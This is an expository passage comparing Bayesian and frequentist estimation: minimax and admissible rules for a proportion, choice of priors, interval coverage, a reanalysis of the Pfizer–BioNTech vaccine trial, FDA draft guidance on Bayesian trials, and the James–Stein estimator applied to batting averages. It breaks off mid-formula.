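Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, shows why constant risk makes (x + 2)/20 the minimax rule. The rule is the posterior mean under a Beta(2, 2) prior, so no rule has a lower average risk when that prior supplies the weights. Its risk is always 0.01, so any other rule must average at least 0.01 and its worst risk cannot be lower than that. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, found minimax rules for several problems after dropping what they called the customary restriction to unbiased estimates.

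The raw proportion and the minimax rule have equal risk where p(1−p) = 0.16, at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. Between those values the minimax rule is better, with 36 per cent less risk at p = 0.5. Outside them the raw proportion is better, and at p = 0.02 its risk is about an eighth of the minimax rule's. The choice between them therefore depends on which values of p matter. A pollster in a close two-candidate race would prefer the minimax rule, but a doctor looking for a rare side effect would prefer the raw proportion, because the minimax rule gives an estimate of 10 per cent even when none of the 16 patients has the side effect.

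One way to choose between the rules is to average their risk over all values of p equally. With 16 trials, this slightly favours the minimax rule over the raw proportion. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* points out that the order reverses in large samples, and the formulas show that this happens at 20 trials. For n trials, the minimax rule adds √n imaginary trials, half of them successes. With 1,600 trials, it beats the raw proportion only when p is between about 0.39 and 0.61, and it reduces the worst risk by just 5 per cent.

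Beta(2, 2) is also hard to defend as a belief because the weight of the minimax prior grows with √n. Someone who used the minimax rule for every trial would hold a prior worth four patients before a trial of 16 and one worth 40 before a trial of 1,600, even for the same drug. The prior controls the worst case under squared error, and a different loss gives a different minimax rule. Suppose we divide the squared error by p(1−p), so that missing by 0.05 counts more when the true chance is 0.02 than when it is 0.5. The raw proportion then has a constant risk of 1/16, and Hoff shows that it is the minimax rule for this loss.

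### Undominated rules are Bayes rules

One rule *dominates* another if it makes the other inadmissible. An estimator that uses only the first eight patients has risk p(1−p)/8, so the raw proportion from all 16 dominates it, and nobody should use the eight-patient estimator. All four rules in the table are admissible, so none of them dominates another.

Laplace's rule has the lowest average risk under a flat prior, so no other rule can dominate it. A dominating rule would have lower risk at some value of p and, because risk functions here are continuous in p, across a small range around that value. The flat prior gives that range some weight, so the dominating rule would have a lower average risk than Laplace's, which is impossible. The same argument works for the rule based on any proper prior that gives weight to every range of p.

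The *complete class theorems*, which go back to Abraham Wald, run in the opposite direction, from admissible rules to priors. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives a geometric argument for them, which is easiest to follow if p can only be 0.2 or 0.5. Each rule is then a point whose coordinates are its risks at those two values. Choosing between two rules at random gives any point on the line between them, so the set of possible points has no dents. If a rule is admissible, no point in the set lies below and to the left of it, so we can draw a straight line through it with the whole set on or above the line. The line's slope gives weights for 0.2 and 0.5 under which no other rule has a lower average risk. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, they are a prior, and the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for it.

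When p can take infinitely many values, the theorem needs conditions. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, set out what holds in each case:

- If the parameter has finitely many possible values, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule.
- If the parameter's range is closed and bounded and all risk functions are continuous, this is still true. A proportion under squared error meets both conditions.
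- If the range is unbounded, as for the mean of a normal distribution, an admissible rule may only be a limit of Bayes rules, and even that needs regularity conditions. Some limits are also inadmissible, such as the ordinary estimate of three or more normal means, which a later section covers.

*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the general theorem that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. Duanmu and Roy remove most of these conditions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities, but these priors are further from anything an analyst could believe.

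Bayesians often cite these theorems as a frequentist reason to be Bayesian, but the raw proportion shows that being a Bayes rule is a weak requirement. The raw proportion is admissible, so it must be a Bayes rule for some prior. Under squared error, the only such priors put all their weight on p = 0 and p = 1. An analyst with such a prior is certain that either every patient will respond or none will. Three responses out of 16 would then be impossible, and the theorem allows any estimate for an impossible result, including 3/16. The raw proportion is also the limit of (x + a)/(16 + 2a) as a shrinks to zero, and under the reweighted loss it is the Bayes rule for a flat prior. So we cannot infer a statistician's beliefs from the fact that their estimator matches some prior.

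Admissibility, which the Carnegie Mellon notes call "a weak property", also allows terrible rules. Always answering 0.5 is admissible because it has zero risk at p = 0.5, and only a rule that gives 0.5 for every possible result can match that. For ten trials, Hoff plots the risks of three admissible rules that give 80 per cent of the weight to a fixed guess of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and concludes that admissibility cannot single out one procedure.

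### Coherent bets

The betting argument derives Bayes' theorem from beliefs instead of risk functions. De Finetti's argument about sure losses, described earlier, also applies to learning from data if some of the bets are conditional. Suppose an analyst considers the following prices fair and will buy or sell at any of them. Each full ticket pays £100 if its event happens.

- A ticket on exactly three of the first 16 patients responding costs £10.
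- A ticket on that result together with a response from the seventeenth patient costs £2.
- A ticket on the seventeenth patient responding, with a refund unless exactly three of the first 16 respond, costs £25.

An opponent sells the analyst the refundable ticket for £25 and a quarter of the £10 ticket for £2.50, and buys the £2 ticket from the analyst. If the number of responses among the first 16 patients is not three, the analyst gets the £25 back, keeps the £2 and loses the £2.50, for a loss of 50p. If exactly three respond, the quarter ticket pays £25, which covers the price of the refundable ticket. The refundable ticket and the £2 ticket then depend on the same patient, so their payments cancel, and the analyst again loses 50p. The loss disappears only if the refundable ticket costs £20, which is 0.2 of £100. That 0.2 is £2 divided by £10, the conditional probability that Bayes' theorem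 uses.

Sosa and colleagues describe another route, from five axioms about preferences. Among other things, preferences must be transitive, and the choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prizes. A person who satisfies the axioms has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The most demanding axiom requires every uncertain event to match some standard event exactly in probability. Many people could not say whether their chance for the seventeenth patient is 0.20 or 0.25. They may reasonably refuse to trade at a single price, and then the argument no longer commits them to a single prior.

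Even if we accept every step of the coherence argument, it restricts only how beliefs fit together, not their content. An enthusiast for the drug could start with a Beta(300, 2) prior. After three responses from 16 patients, the posterior mean would be 303/318, or about 0.95. These beliefs are coherent, and the estimator is admissible because the prior gives some weight to every range of p. The coherence and admissibility arguments give us reason to act as if we had a prior, but no way to choose one.

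### Where the prior comes from

*Subjective* Bayesians answer that the prior should record what the analyst, or an expert, actually believes. People can put numbers on a belief by expressing it as results from imaginary trials. A doctor who expects a third of patients to respond, and would give that opinion the same weight as results from 12 patients, has a Beta(4, 8) prior. Three responses out of 16 then give an estimate of 7/28, or 0.25. The doctor can check the prior by imagining other results. With no responses in 16 patients, the estimate would be 4/28, or about 0.14. If seeing that result would persuade the doctor that the chance is well below 0.14, the prior is too strong. The method uses knowledge that other methods ignore, but it faces the earlier objection that readers may not share the prior.

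*Reference* priors are meant to avoid that problem by following from the statistical model alone. The flat prior is the oldest candidate, but it depends on the scale. BenZvi's *Parameter Estimation* gives the example of two theorists who know only that a particle's mass lies between 0 and 1. One uses a flat prior for the mass and the other a flat prior for its square, so their claims of ignorance contradict each other. Likewise, in the drug trial, the chance that two patients both respond is p², and a flat prior for p² is a Beta(2, 1) prior for p. With three responses, this prior gives an estimate for p of 5/19, or 0.26, instead of Laplace's 0.22.

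The Jeffreys prior removes this dependence. It is proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how well the data can distinguish neighbouring values of the parameter. For 16 trials the information is 16/(p(1−p)), so the prior is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is Beta(½, ½). An analyst who applies the same rule to p² instead of p gets the same posterior. However, the prior depends on the design of the experiment, so two designs that produce the same data can give different posteriors.

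An *evidence-based* prior replaces some of the imaginary trials with real ones from earlier data. If 10 of 40 patients responded in a previous study, a Beta(10, 30) prior gives an estimate of 13/56, or 0.23. But the earlier patients may have been younger or less ill. An analyst who counts each of them as half a patient has a Beta(5, 15) prior and an estimate of 8/36, or 0.22. Readers can check the earlier results, which is an advantage over an expert's opinion, but someone still has to judge how relevant those results are.

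If we know only that p lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8, the minimax rule has lower risk than the raw proportion at every possible value of p. A frequentist then has reason to prefer it without assigning probabilities within that range. *Improving on the MLE of p for a Binomial(n,p)* examines this kind of problem, in which p is known to be near one half, and finds that many Bayes estimators can dominate maximum likelihood.

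### How good does a prior have to be?

Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, asked which priors lead to a better estimate than the best frequentist rule. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, present the result in a simple form. Let the Bayesian give weight w to the unbiased estimate and weight 1 − w to a prior guess. If the unbiased estimate has variance σ² and the guess misses the truth by d, the Bayesian's risk is

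w²σ² + (1−w)²d².

This is less than σ² exactly when

d²/σ² < (1 + w)/(1 − w).

A guess within one standard error (σ) of the truth is therefore good enough at any weight. A worse guess can still help if the Bayesian gives it little enough weight. The minimax rule for 16 trials, for example, gives the data a weight of 0.8, so the right-hand side is 9 and the guess of 0.5 may miss by up to three standard errors. When p is 0.2, the standard error is 0.1 and the guess misses by exactly three standard errors, which is why the two risk functions cross there. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that a Bayesian loses only by being both "misguided" and "stubborn".

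Samaniego tested this on 99 students, in an experiment that Neath and Langenfeld describe. The students had to estimate what proportion of the 758 pages in an edition of Somerset Maugham's novel *Of Human Bondage* began with a word of six or more letters. Each student gave a prior guess and a weight for the data, which would be a random sample of ten pages. The true proportion was 228/758, or 0.3008, and the guesses ranged widely around it.

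For 88 of the 99 students, the Bayesian estimator had a lower risk than the sample proportion, which is the best unbiased estimator. Sixty-six students made guesses so close that the guesses alone, without any data, would have had a lower risk. One student guessed 0.73, which was far too high, but gave the data a weight of 0.8, and the resulting estimator still had a slightly lower mean squared error than the sample proportion (0.0208 against 0.0210).

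The result is strong evidence that people don't need precise knowledge to gain from a prior. But all 99 students were guessing the same number, about something familiar to every reader, and ten pages is a very small sample. Their success doesn't show that doctors would do as well with the response rate of a new drug, where hope might bias every guess in the same direction. Samaniego and Reneau conclude that the better method for a given application depends crucially on the quality of the prior information. But nobody can check the inequality in advance, since d depends on the unknown truth. An analyst who doubts a guess can protect against a large error by counting the guess as fewer imaginary trials.

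### Intervals for a proportion

The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion takes the estimate and adds or subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors. With n trials and a raw proportion p̂, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1−p̂)/n).

The 95 per cent Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For three responses in 16 patients it runs from −0.004 to 0.379, although a chance cannot be negative. With no responses, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The Jeffreys credible interval leaves out 2.5 per cent of the posterior probability at each end, and for three responses it runs from 0.056 to 0.421. For no responses, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) sets the lower limit to zero, and the upper limit is 0.143.

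The probabilities of the 17 possible results give the coverage of both intervals.

| True p | Textbook interval | Jeffreys interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 92% |

The textbook interval does badly because the same data determine both its centre and its width. When p is small, a low count moves the centre down and also makes the interval too short to include p. If p is 0.1, for example, the chance of no responses is 0.9^16, or 18.5 per cent, and the interval misses p whenever this happens.

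Larger samples help less than most people expect. Brown and colleagues found that when p is 0.5, the coverage is 95.1 per cent with 17 trials, 90.4 per cent with 18 and 91.9 per cent with 40. When p is 0.005, the coverage is 94.5 per cent with 591 trials and 79.2 per cent with 592. Coverage can drop this suddenly because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 591 trials, the interval for a single success just includes 0.005, and with 592 it just excludes it. The probability of a single success is about 15 per cent, so coverage falls by that amount. Many textbooks say to use the formula only if np and n(1−p) are at least 5 or 10, but with 40 trials and p = 0.5 both are 20 and the coverage is still below 95 per cent. Brown and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the interval.

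The Jeffreys interval also has uneven coverage. For 16 trials, coverage falls to a minimum of about 90 per cent just below p = 0.007 and just above p = 0.143. But Brown and colleagues found that its coverage, averaged over all values of p, is very close to 95 per cent even in small samples. This is partly guaranteed, because any 95 per cent credible interval has 95 per cent coverage on average over its own prior, for the same reason that the two average risks agreed in the coin example. More usefully, the Jeffreys interval's coverage stays fairly close to 95 per cent at most individual values of p, and weighting all values of p equally hardly changes the average.

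A frequentist who insists on at least 95 per cent coverage at every p can use the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which runs from 0.040 to 0.456 for three responses. It contains every value of p for which the probability of three or more responses and the probability of three or fewer are both at least 2.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because its true coverage is often well above 95 per cent. If we count only half the probability of exactly three responses in each calculation, the limits move inwards and almost match those of the Jeffreys interval, which therefore has a frequentist justification too.

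For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the *Wilson interval*, a frequentist method that calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. For larger samples they prefer the *Agresti–Coull interval* because it is easy to remember. To compute its simplest form, the analyst adds two successes and two failures to the data and then uses the textbook formula. With 16 trials, its centre is (x + 2)/20, which is also the minimax estimate. For three responses, the interval runs from 0.060 to 0.440.

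Credible intervals from stronger priors can have much worse coverage. Neath and Langenfeld also compared the 99 students' 95 per cent credible intervals with the standard frequentist interval, treating the sample proportion as normally distributed with a known variance. They used a loss that increases with an interval's length and with the distance by which it misses. Ninety of the students' intervals had lower risk than the frequentist interval, but 14 of those 90 had coverage below 95 per cent. The lowest coverage was 69.4 per cent, for a student who guessed 0.11 and gave the data a weight of only 0.3. That student's interval had lower risk because it was short and its misses were usually small, so lower risk does not guarantee that an interval will contain the true proportion 95 times in 100.

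## The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial

A strong prior can give a credible interval poor coverage, but with a weak prior and enough data, credible and confidence intervals nearly coincide, as they did in the 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine. The companies randomly assigned more than 43,000 people to the vaccine or a placebo and counted cases of Covid-19 that began at least seven days after the second dose. Among participants with no sign of earlier infection, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

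*Vaccine efficacy* is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of illness. The two groups had almost the same total follow-up time, 2,214 and 2,222 person-years, so the ratio of the two rates is close to 8/162 and the estimated efficacy is 95.0 per cent. The companies reported a 95 per cent credible interval from 90.3 to 97.6 per cent.

### A prior worth less than two cases

The companies did not publish the full details of their model, so Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, reconstructed it. They treat the 170 cases as 170 trials and write θ for the chance that a case comes from the vaccine group. If the vaccine does nothing, θ is one half, because the groups are the same size. If the efficacy is VE, written as a fraction, a vaccinated person has 1 − VE times the usual risk. Therefore

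θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE) and VE = 1 − θ/(1 − θ).

An efficacy of 30 per cent corresponds to a θ of 0.7/1.7, or about 0.4118. The companies used a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.4118. Its first parameter would have been exactly 0.7 if they had not rounded the mean.

This prior has the weight of 1.7 imaginary cases. Senn (2021) puts its variance at about 1/11, which means a standard deviation of 0.3 for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. The prior is also more optimistic than its centre suggests, with a 19 per cent probability that the efficacy is above 90 per cent. At the other extreme, its central 95 per cent interval includes vaccines that multiply the risk of illness by 27. The mean efficacy under this prior is minus infinity, because θ/(1 − θ) grows without limit as θ approaches 1. The prior is therefore "centred on 30 per cent" only in the sense that the mean of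 θ corresponds to an efficacy of 30 per cent. The mean efficacy is different for the same reason that a prior can be flat for a particle's mass but not for its square.

Adding the 8 and 162 real cases gives a Beta(8.700102, 163) posterior, under which the mean efficacy is 94.6 per cent. As Ji and Yuan point out, the reported 95.0 per cent is the raw estimate, not the posterior mean. The probability that the efficacy exceeds 90 per cent rises from 0.19 before the trial to 0.98 after it.

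A frequentist can analyse the same 170 cases with the Clopper–Pearson method. The 95 per cent confidence interval for θ is 0.0205 to 0.0906, corresponding to an efficacy of 90.0 to 97.9 per cent. The lower limit for θ is the 2.5 per cent point of a Beta(8, 163) distribution, and the upper limit is the 97.5 per cent point of a Beta(9, 162) distribution. The interval is very close to the credible interval because the trial's posterior differs from each of these distributions by no more than one case in either group.

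### The same cases under heavier priors

The next table shows the results for the same data under different priors. Ji and Yuan calculated the results for the first and third priors. The last three priors have the same centre and differ only in weight.

| Prior for θ | Imaginary cases | Posterior mean efficacy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0, 0), improper | 0 | 95.0% | 90.9 to 97.9 |
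| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 1 | 94.7% | 90.5 to 97.7 |
| Beta(0.700102, 1), used in the trial | 1.7 | 94.6% | 90.3 to 97.6 |
| Beta(7, 10) | 17 | 91.2% | 86.0 to 95.2 |
| Beta(70, 100) | 170 | 70.1% | 62.0 to 77.1 |

With as many imaginary cases as real ones, the estimate falls to 70 per cent and the credible interval no longer overlaps the confidence interval. About 23 imaginary cases with the same centre would be enough to lower the estimate to 90 per cent.

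If the 170 imaginary cases had come from a real earlier trial, 70 of them in the vaccine group and 100 in the placebo group, a frequentist could pool the two trials. The totals would be 78 vaccine cases and 262 placebo cases, and the frequentist would also estimate an efficacy of 70 per cent. The low figure therefore comes from adding evidence that points to an efficacy of 30 per cent, which a statistician of either school could do. Most would refuse to pool trials with such different results until they knew why they differed.

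Ji and Yuan also question the trial's likelihood. The investigators followed two groups of people and waited for illness, so Ji and Yuan prefer a model with a separate infection rate for each group. This model gives an interval from 90.9 to 97.9, slightly shorter than the published one. But in their sensitivity analysis, the trial's simpler model gives exactly the same interval under an improper prior. The small difference therefore comes from the prior, and the choice of likelihood hardly matters here.

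### When the two schools have to agree

In some problems, the two schools' intervals agree exactly. Suppose n measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ, and their average is x̄. Over repeated samples, x̄ varies around θ with a standard error of σ/√n. The normal density depends only on the distance between x̄ and θ, so the curve has the same shape whether we fix θ and vary x̄ or the reverse. Under a flat prior, the posterior for θ is therefore normal, with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ/√n, and both schools report the 95% interval x̄ ± 1.96σ/√n.

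Many other problems come to resemble this one as the sample grows. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* states that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance 1/(nI), where n is the sample size and I is the Fisher information in one observation. Over repeated samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate varies around the true value with the same variance, so credible intervals are approximately confidence intervals.

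This happens because the log-likelihood is a sum of n terms. Near its peak it is roughly a parabola, and the likelihood's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A smooth prior is almost constant over such a narrow range, so multiplying the likelihood by it hardly changes its shape. If the vaccine trial had produced a hundred times as many cases in the same ratio, even the Beta(70, 100) prior would have given an estimate of 94.7 per cent.

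The theorem holds only under certain conditions:

- The model must be correct. Under a wrong model, the posterior usually settles on the best-fitting value, but its width can be wrong, so its credible intervals can have the wrong coverage however large the sample.
- The likelihood must vary smoothly with the parameter. The likelihood for the German tanks drops abruptly to zero below the highest captured number, so the posterior never becomes normal.
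- The data must be able to distinguish the true value from the alternatives, and the true value must not lie at the edge of its range. A perfect vaccine would have a θ of zero, and no normal curve around zero could describe a quantity that cannot be negative.
- The prior must be continuous and positive around the true value. If a prior rules out efficacies above 90 per cent, no amount of data can bring them back.
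- The number of unknowns must stay fixed, or at least grow slowly compared with the data. A later section describes a survey with so many unknowns that the agreement fails.

The theorem also does not specify how large the sample must be. For smooth one-parameter models of continuous data, the coverage of a one-sided credible limit usually differs from its stated level by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The Jeffreys prior reduces this difference to the order of 1/n. Statisticians call a prior with this property a *matching prior*.

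With ten independent waiting times between arrivals at an unknown rate λ, a flat prior for λ gives a 95 per cent upper credible limit that is above the true rate in 97.3 per cent of repeated samples, and a 95 per cent lower limit that is below it in only 90.4 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/λ, gives exactly 95 per cent for both. With a thousand waiting times, the flat prior's upper limit would be above the true rate in about 95.3 per cent of samples. If a model has several parameters, however, the prior that brings coverage closest to 95 per cent can depend on which parameter the analyst wants to estimate, so there may be no single prior that suits every question.

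Some researchers who use both approaches say the two seldom lead to different conclusions. In *All About That Bayes* (2026), a focus group of software-engineering researchers, one participant said that even many of the group's own published papers had "rarely found a big difference" between the two kinds of result. The participants valued the Bayesian analyses for other reasons, such as getting a probability distribution instead of a yes-or-no answer. They favour Bayesian methods and were recalling their experience rather than counting cases, but their accounts fit what the theorem predicts for weak priors and ample data.

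### Equal numbers, different questions

Ji and Yuan found that a table in the trial's published report correctly labels 90.3 to 97.6 as a credible interval, while the text calls the same range a confidence interval. They attribute the mistake to the shared abbreviation "CI" and suggest "BI" for the Bayesian interval.

The mistake did not change any decision, but only the credible interval gives a probability that this vaccine's efficacy lies in the range. Ji and Yuan argue that such a probability answers the clinical question directly, and they would have given the posterior probabilities more prominence. They are right about what doctors want to know. Any reasonable weak prior would be adequate for this trial, though that would not be true for a trial with only eight cases in all.

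Exact agreement can be a reason to doubt the Bayesian answer. In *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), Andrew Gelman, a prominent Bayesian statistician, considers an estimate one standard error above zero. Under a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 84 per cent. A frequentist test of the hypothesis that the effect is zero or negative has a p-value of 0.16, meaning an estimate at least this high would occur 16 per cent of the time if the effect were zero. The two figures come from the same normal curve and add up to one. Few people would see a p-value of 0.16 as strong evidence, but a Bayesian who takes the 84 per cent literally should be willing to offer odds of five to one that the effect is positive, even though the estimate could easily be noise.

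Gelman blames the flat prior, which makes an effect of a thousand standard errors as plausible as an effect of one, although most real effects are modest. A prior can therefore give good coverage without being a sensible description of what we know. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of one standard error, the probability falls to 76 per cent, or odds of about three to one. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) include the "terrible inference" that flat or weak priors can cause among the flaws in their own school's methods.

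### A frequentist distribution for the parameter

Frequentists can also draw a curve over the possible values of a parameter. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, recommend publishing a whole *confidence distribution* instead of a single interval. Its 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points are the limits of the 95 per cent confidence interval, its 5 and 95 per cent points are the limits of the 90 per cent interval, and so on for every level.

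They show that the confidence in a statement such as "the parameter is at most 5" equals the p-value from a test of that statement against the alternative that the parameter is larger. In the vaccine trial, if the efficacy were exactly 90 per cent, the probability that 8 or fewer of the 170 cases would be in the vaccinated group is 0.024. The confidence that the efficacy is at most 90 per cent is therefore 2.4 per cent, and the confidence that it is higher is 97.6 per cent. Ji and Yuan's posterior probability that it is higher is 98 per cent.

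In Schweder and Hjort's simplest example, someone observes one waiting time t from an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. The confidence that the mean is at most ψ is exp(−t/ψ). After a wait of ten hours, the 90 per cent interval for the mean runs from 3.3 to 195 hours. A Bayesian with a prior proportional to 1/ψ gets the same curve as a posterior. Fisher had proposed such distributions in 1930 under the name "fiducial" and insisted that they were ordinary probability distributions. Schweder and Hjort avoid that claim and treat the curve as a distribution of confidence, still justified by the coverage of its intervals.

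In a study of Norwegian monetary policy, economists wanted to estimate the ratio of two regression coefficients that could not be negative, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from zero to infinity. The interval was certain to contain the ratio because it included every possible value. Schweder and Hjort call this "an embarrassing conceptual problem", since such an interval ought to have a confidence of 100 per cent. The method's long-run rate is still 95 per cent, but that figure is plainly wrong for this interval.

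Confidence distributions are also harder to update. A Bayesian multiplies the earlier posterior by the likelihood of the new data, but a frequentist must first convert the earlier confidence distribution into a likelihood. The same distribution can correspond to several likelihoods, depending on how the earlier researchers collected their data, so Schweder and Hjort ask researchers to publish that information along with the distribution. Once both data sets are expressed as likelihoods, the frequentist can multiply them without needing a prior.

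### Checking a prior against the data

The Beta(70, 100) prior is coherent, and its posterior is correctly calculated, but few people would accept an efficacy of 70 per cent after seeing 8 cases against 162. Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have defended this reaction. They regard the prior as a testable part of the model, like the choice of a normal or a binomial distribution. In their view, an analyst should compare the data the whole model predicts with the actual data, and revise the model if the two clash.

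The statistician George Box proposed one such check, which averages the probability of each possible result over the prior. Under the trial's own prior, the chance of 8 or fewer vaccinated cases among 170 is about 13 per cent, so the result is unsurprising. Both of the heavier priors fail the check badly, because the chance is about 4 in 100,000 under Beta(7, 10) and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ under Beta(70, 100).

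A strict subjective Bayesian has reason to object to replacing the prior after a failed check. If the prior recorded the analyst's beliefs, Bayes' theorem has already accounted for how surprising the data were, and replacing the prior uses the same data twice. The reply is that hardly anyone's prior is a complete record of their beliefs. Someone who chose Beta(70, 100) probably never considered a vaccine that prevents nearly all illness, and the failed check is a reason to consider one.

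A more serious weakness of these checks is that they are least sensitive when the prior matters most. If the trial had stopped after five cases, all on placebo, the Beta(70, 100) prior would have given that result a probability of 7 per cent, too high to suggest a problem with the prior. Yet the posterior mean efficacy would have been 33 per cent, determined almost entirely by the prior. With little data, a prior can pass the check and still be badly wrong, so the analyst has to justify it on other grounds.

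### What the American regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether a company's prior and its standard of proof are acceptable. For Covid-19 vaccines, it wanted an observed efficacy of at least 50 per cent and a confidence interval entirely above 30 per cent. Pfizer and BioNTech's rule for success combined Bayesian and frequentist methods. At the final analysis, the posterior probability that the efficacy exceeded 30 per cent had to be higher than 98.6 per cent. The companies chose that figure to keep the *type I error rate*, the chance of declaring success when the efficacy is really no better than 30 per cent, at or below 2.5 per cent across the interim and final analyses. The result easily exceeded this threshold. A result of 55 cases in the vaccine group and 115 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 52 per cent, would also have passed.

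The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from January 2026, describes this approach as calibrating the success criterion to the type I error rate. It considers calibration suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complex design, or that have priors with no outside information. It also accepts two other ways to set the bar:

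- If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the company and the FDA can take the posterior probability at face value. A 98 per cent probability that a drug works leaves a 2 per cent probability that it doesn't, and they can judge whether that is low enough for the disease in question.
- They can weigh the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one, and choose the criterion with the smallest expected loss.

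The draft is strictest about priors that borrow from earlier studies. A company should fix the prior before the trial and explain how it searched for evidence, including evidence that the drug might not work. It should also state how many patients' worth of data the prior represents, simulate what would happen if the new data contradicted it, and repeat the final analysis with other reasonable priors. The FDA gives the example of a trial in children of a drug already tested in adults. If the company used the adult results at full weight as the prior, the prior alone would often meet the usual criterion for success, regardless of the results in children. The draft therefore recommends giving such evidence less weight.

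A *mixture prior*, which combines an informative prior with a vague one, does this automatically. If the vaccine's analysts had given equal weight to Beta(70, 100) and the trial's own vague prior, nearly all the weight would have moved to the vague prior, because the data are far more probable under it, and the estimate would again be 94.6 per cent. The FDA notes that borrowing can be useful when the earlier evidence is relevant. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a phase 3 trial that formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial.

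In its draft, the FDA rejects the type I error rate as a measure of how much information a prior borrows. The rate is calculated assuming the drug has no effect, while the prior rests on evidence that it has one, a combination the FDA calls "philosophically inconsistent". Friede and Röver (2026) similarly argue in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"* that error rates under fixed conditions may not reflect the aims of a Bayesian analysis with an informative prior. If the worry is that an assumption might be wrong, they suggest changing the likelihood to allow for that.

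For trials without calibration, the FDA asks how often the design would reach correct conclusions, averaged over a prior. The result depends on whose prior is used. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) separates the investigator's prior, which produces the posterior, from a reviewer's prior, which determines how often the conclusions would be right. An investigator with a very wide prior treats huge effects as plausible and so calculates a low risk of error, while a reviewer who expects smaller effects can calculate a high risk for the same design. The FDA's approach is to try several such priors, including pessimistic ones. The paper also finds that when the investigator and reviewer share a prior, a conclusion that the drug works becomes less informative with each additional interim analysis, unless the investigator corrects for them.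 A later section examines early stopping.

The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in September 2026, when *bayprior* (2026) introduced software for documenting and testing priors. According to *bayprior*, the FDA wants companies to show that their conclusions hold under different priors but does not prescribe tools for this. Analysts often choose a prior informally and check by eye whether it conflicts with the data.

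## Batting averages and the gain from biased estimates

The vaccine trial had one efficacy to estimate, so its analysts had to choose a prior. An analyst with many similar quantities to estimate can work out a prior from the data, and the resulting estimates can be better than the raw ones even by frequentist standards. Efron and Morris demonstrated this with baseball batting averages in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975).

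A player's batting average is hits divided by official times at bat. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 times at bat in April or early May 1970, and tried to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Most players had another 200 to 600 times at bat, enough to treat the later average as the truth. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to count against their method.

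Each player's raw average is the unbiased, maximum-likelihood estimate. The *James–Stein estimator* instead moves every raw average towards the group's average of 0.265. For these data, it keeps only about a fifth of each player's distance from that average.

| Player | First 45 times at bat | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
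| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Swoboda | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.230 |
| Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.226 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Total squared error, all 18 players | 0.075 | 0.022 | |

The James–Stein estimate was closer than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players, the exceptions being Rodriguez, Swoboda and (barely) Clemente. Thurman Munson's raw average was 0.138 too low, and shrinkage reduced that error to 0.072. Rodriguez's raw average was almost exactly right, and shrinkage raised his error from 0.004 to 0.028. Efron and Morris did their own calculation on a transformed scale, where each measurement has a variance close to 1. On that scale, the total squared errors were 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates, a ratio of 3.5.

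Most of that gain comes from giving little weight to averages based on only 45 times at bat. Ignoring the individual records and predicting 0.265 for every player would have given a total squared error of 0.024, almost as good as James–Stein. Nobody could have known in April that the individual records were worth so little, but the James–Stein formula uses the 18 averages to estimate how much weight to give them.

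### Stein's theorem

Suppose we have d independent measurements y₁, …, y_d of d unknown means θ₁, …, θ_d. Each measurement is normally distributed around its own mean with variance 1, and the loss is the total squared error. If we use the raw measurements as estimates, the risk is d, whatever the true means are. The statistician Charles Stein proved in 1956 that for three or more means the raw measurements are inadmissible. Five years later, Stein and Willard James published a simple rule that dominates them:

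(1 − (d−2)/‖y‖²) y,

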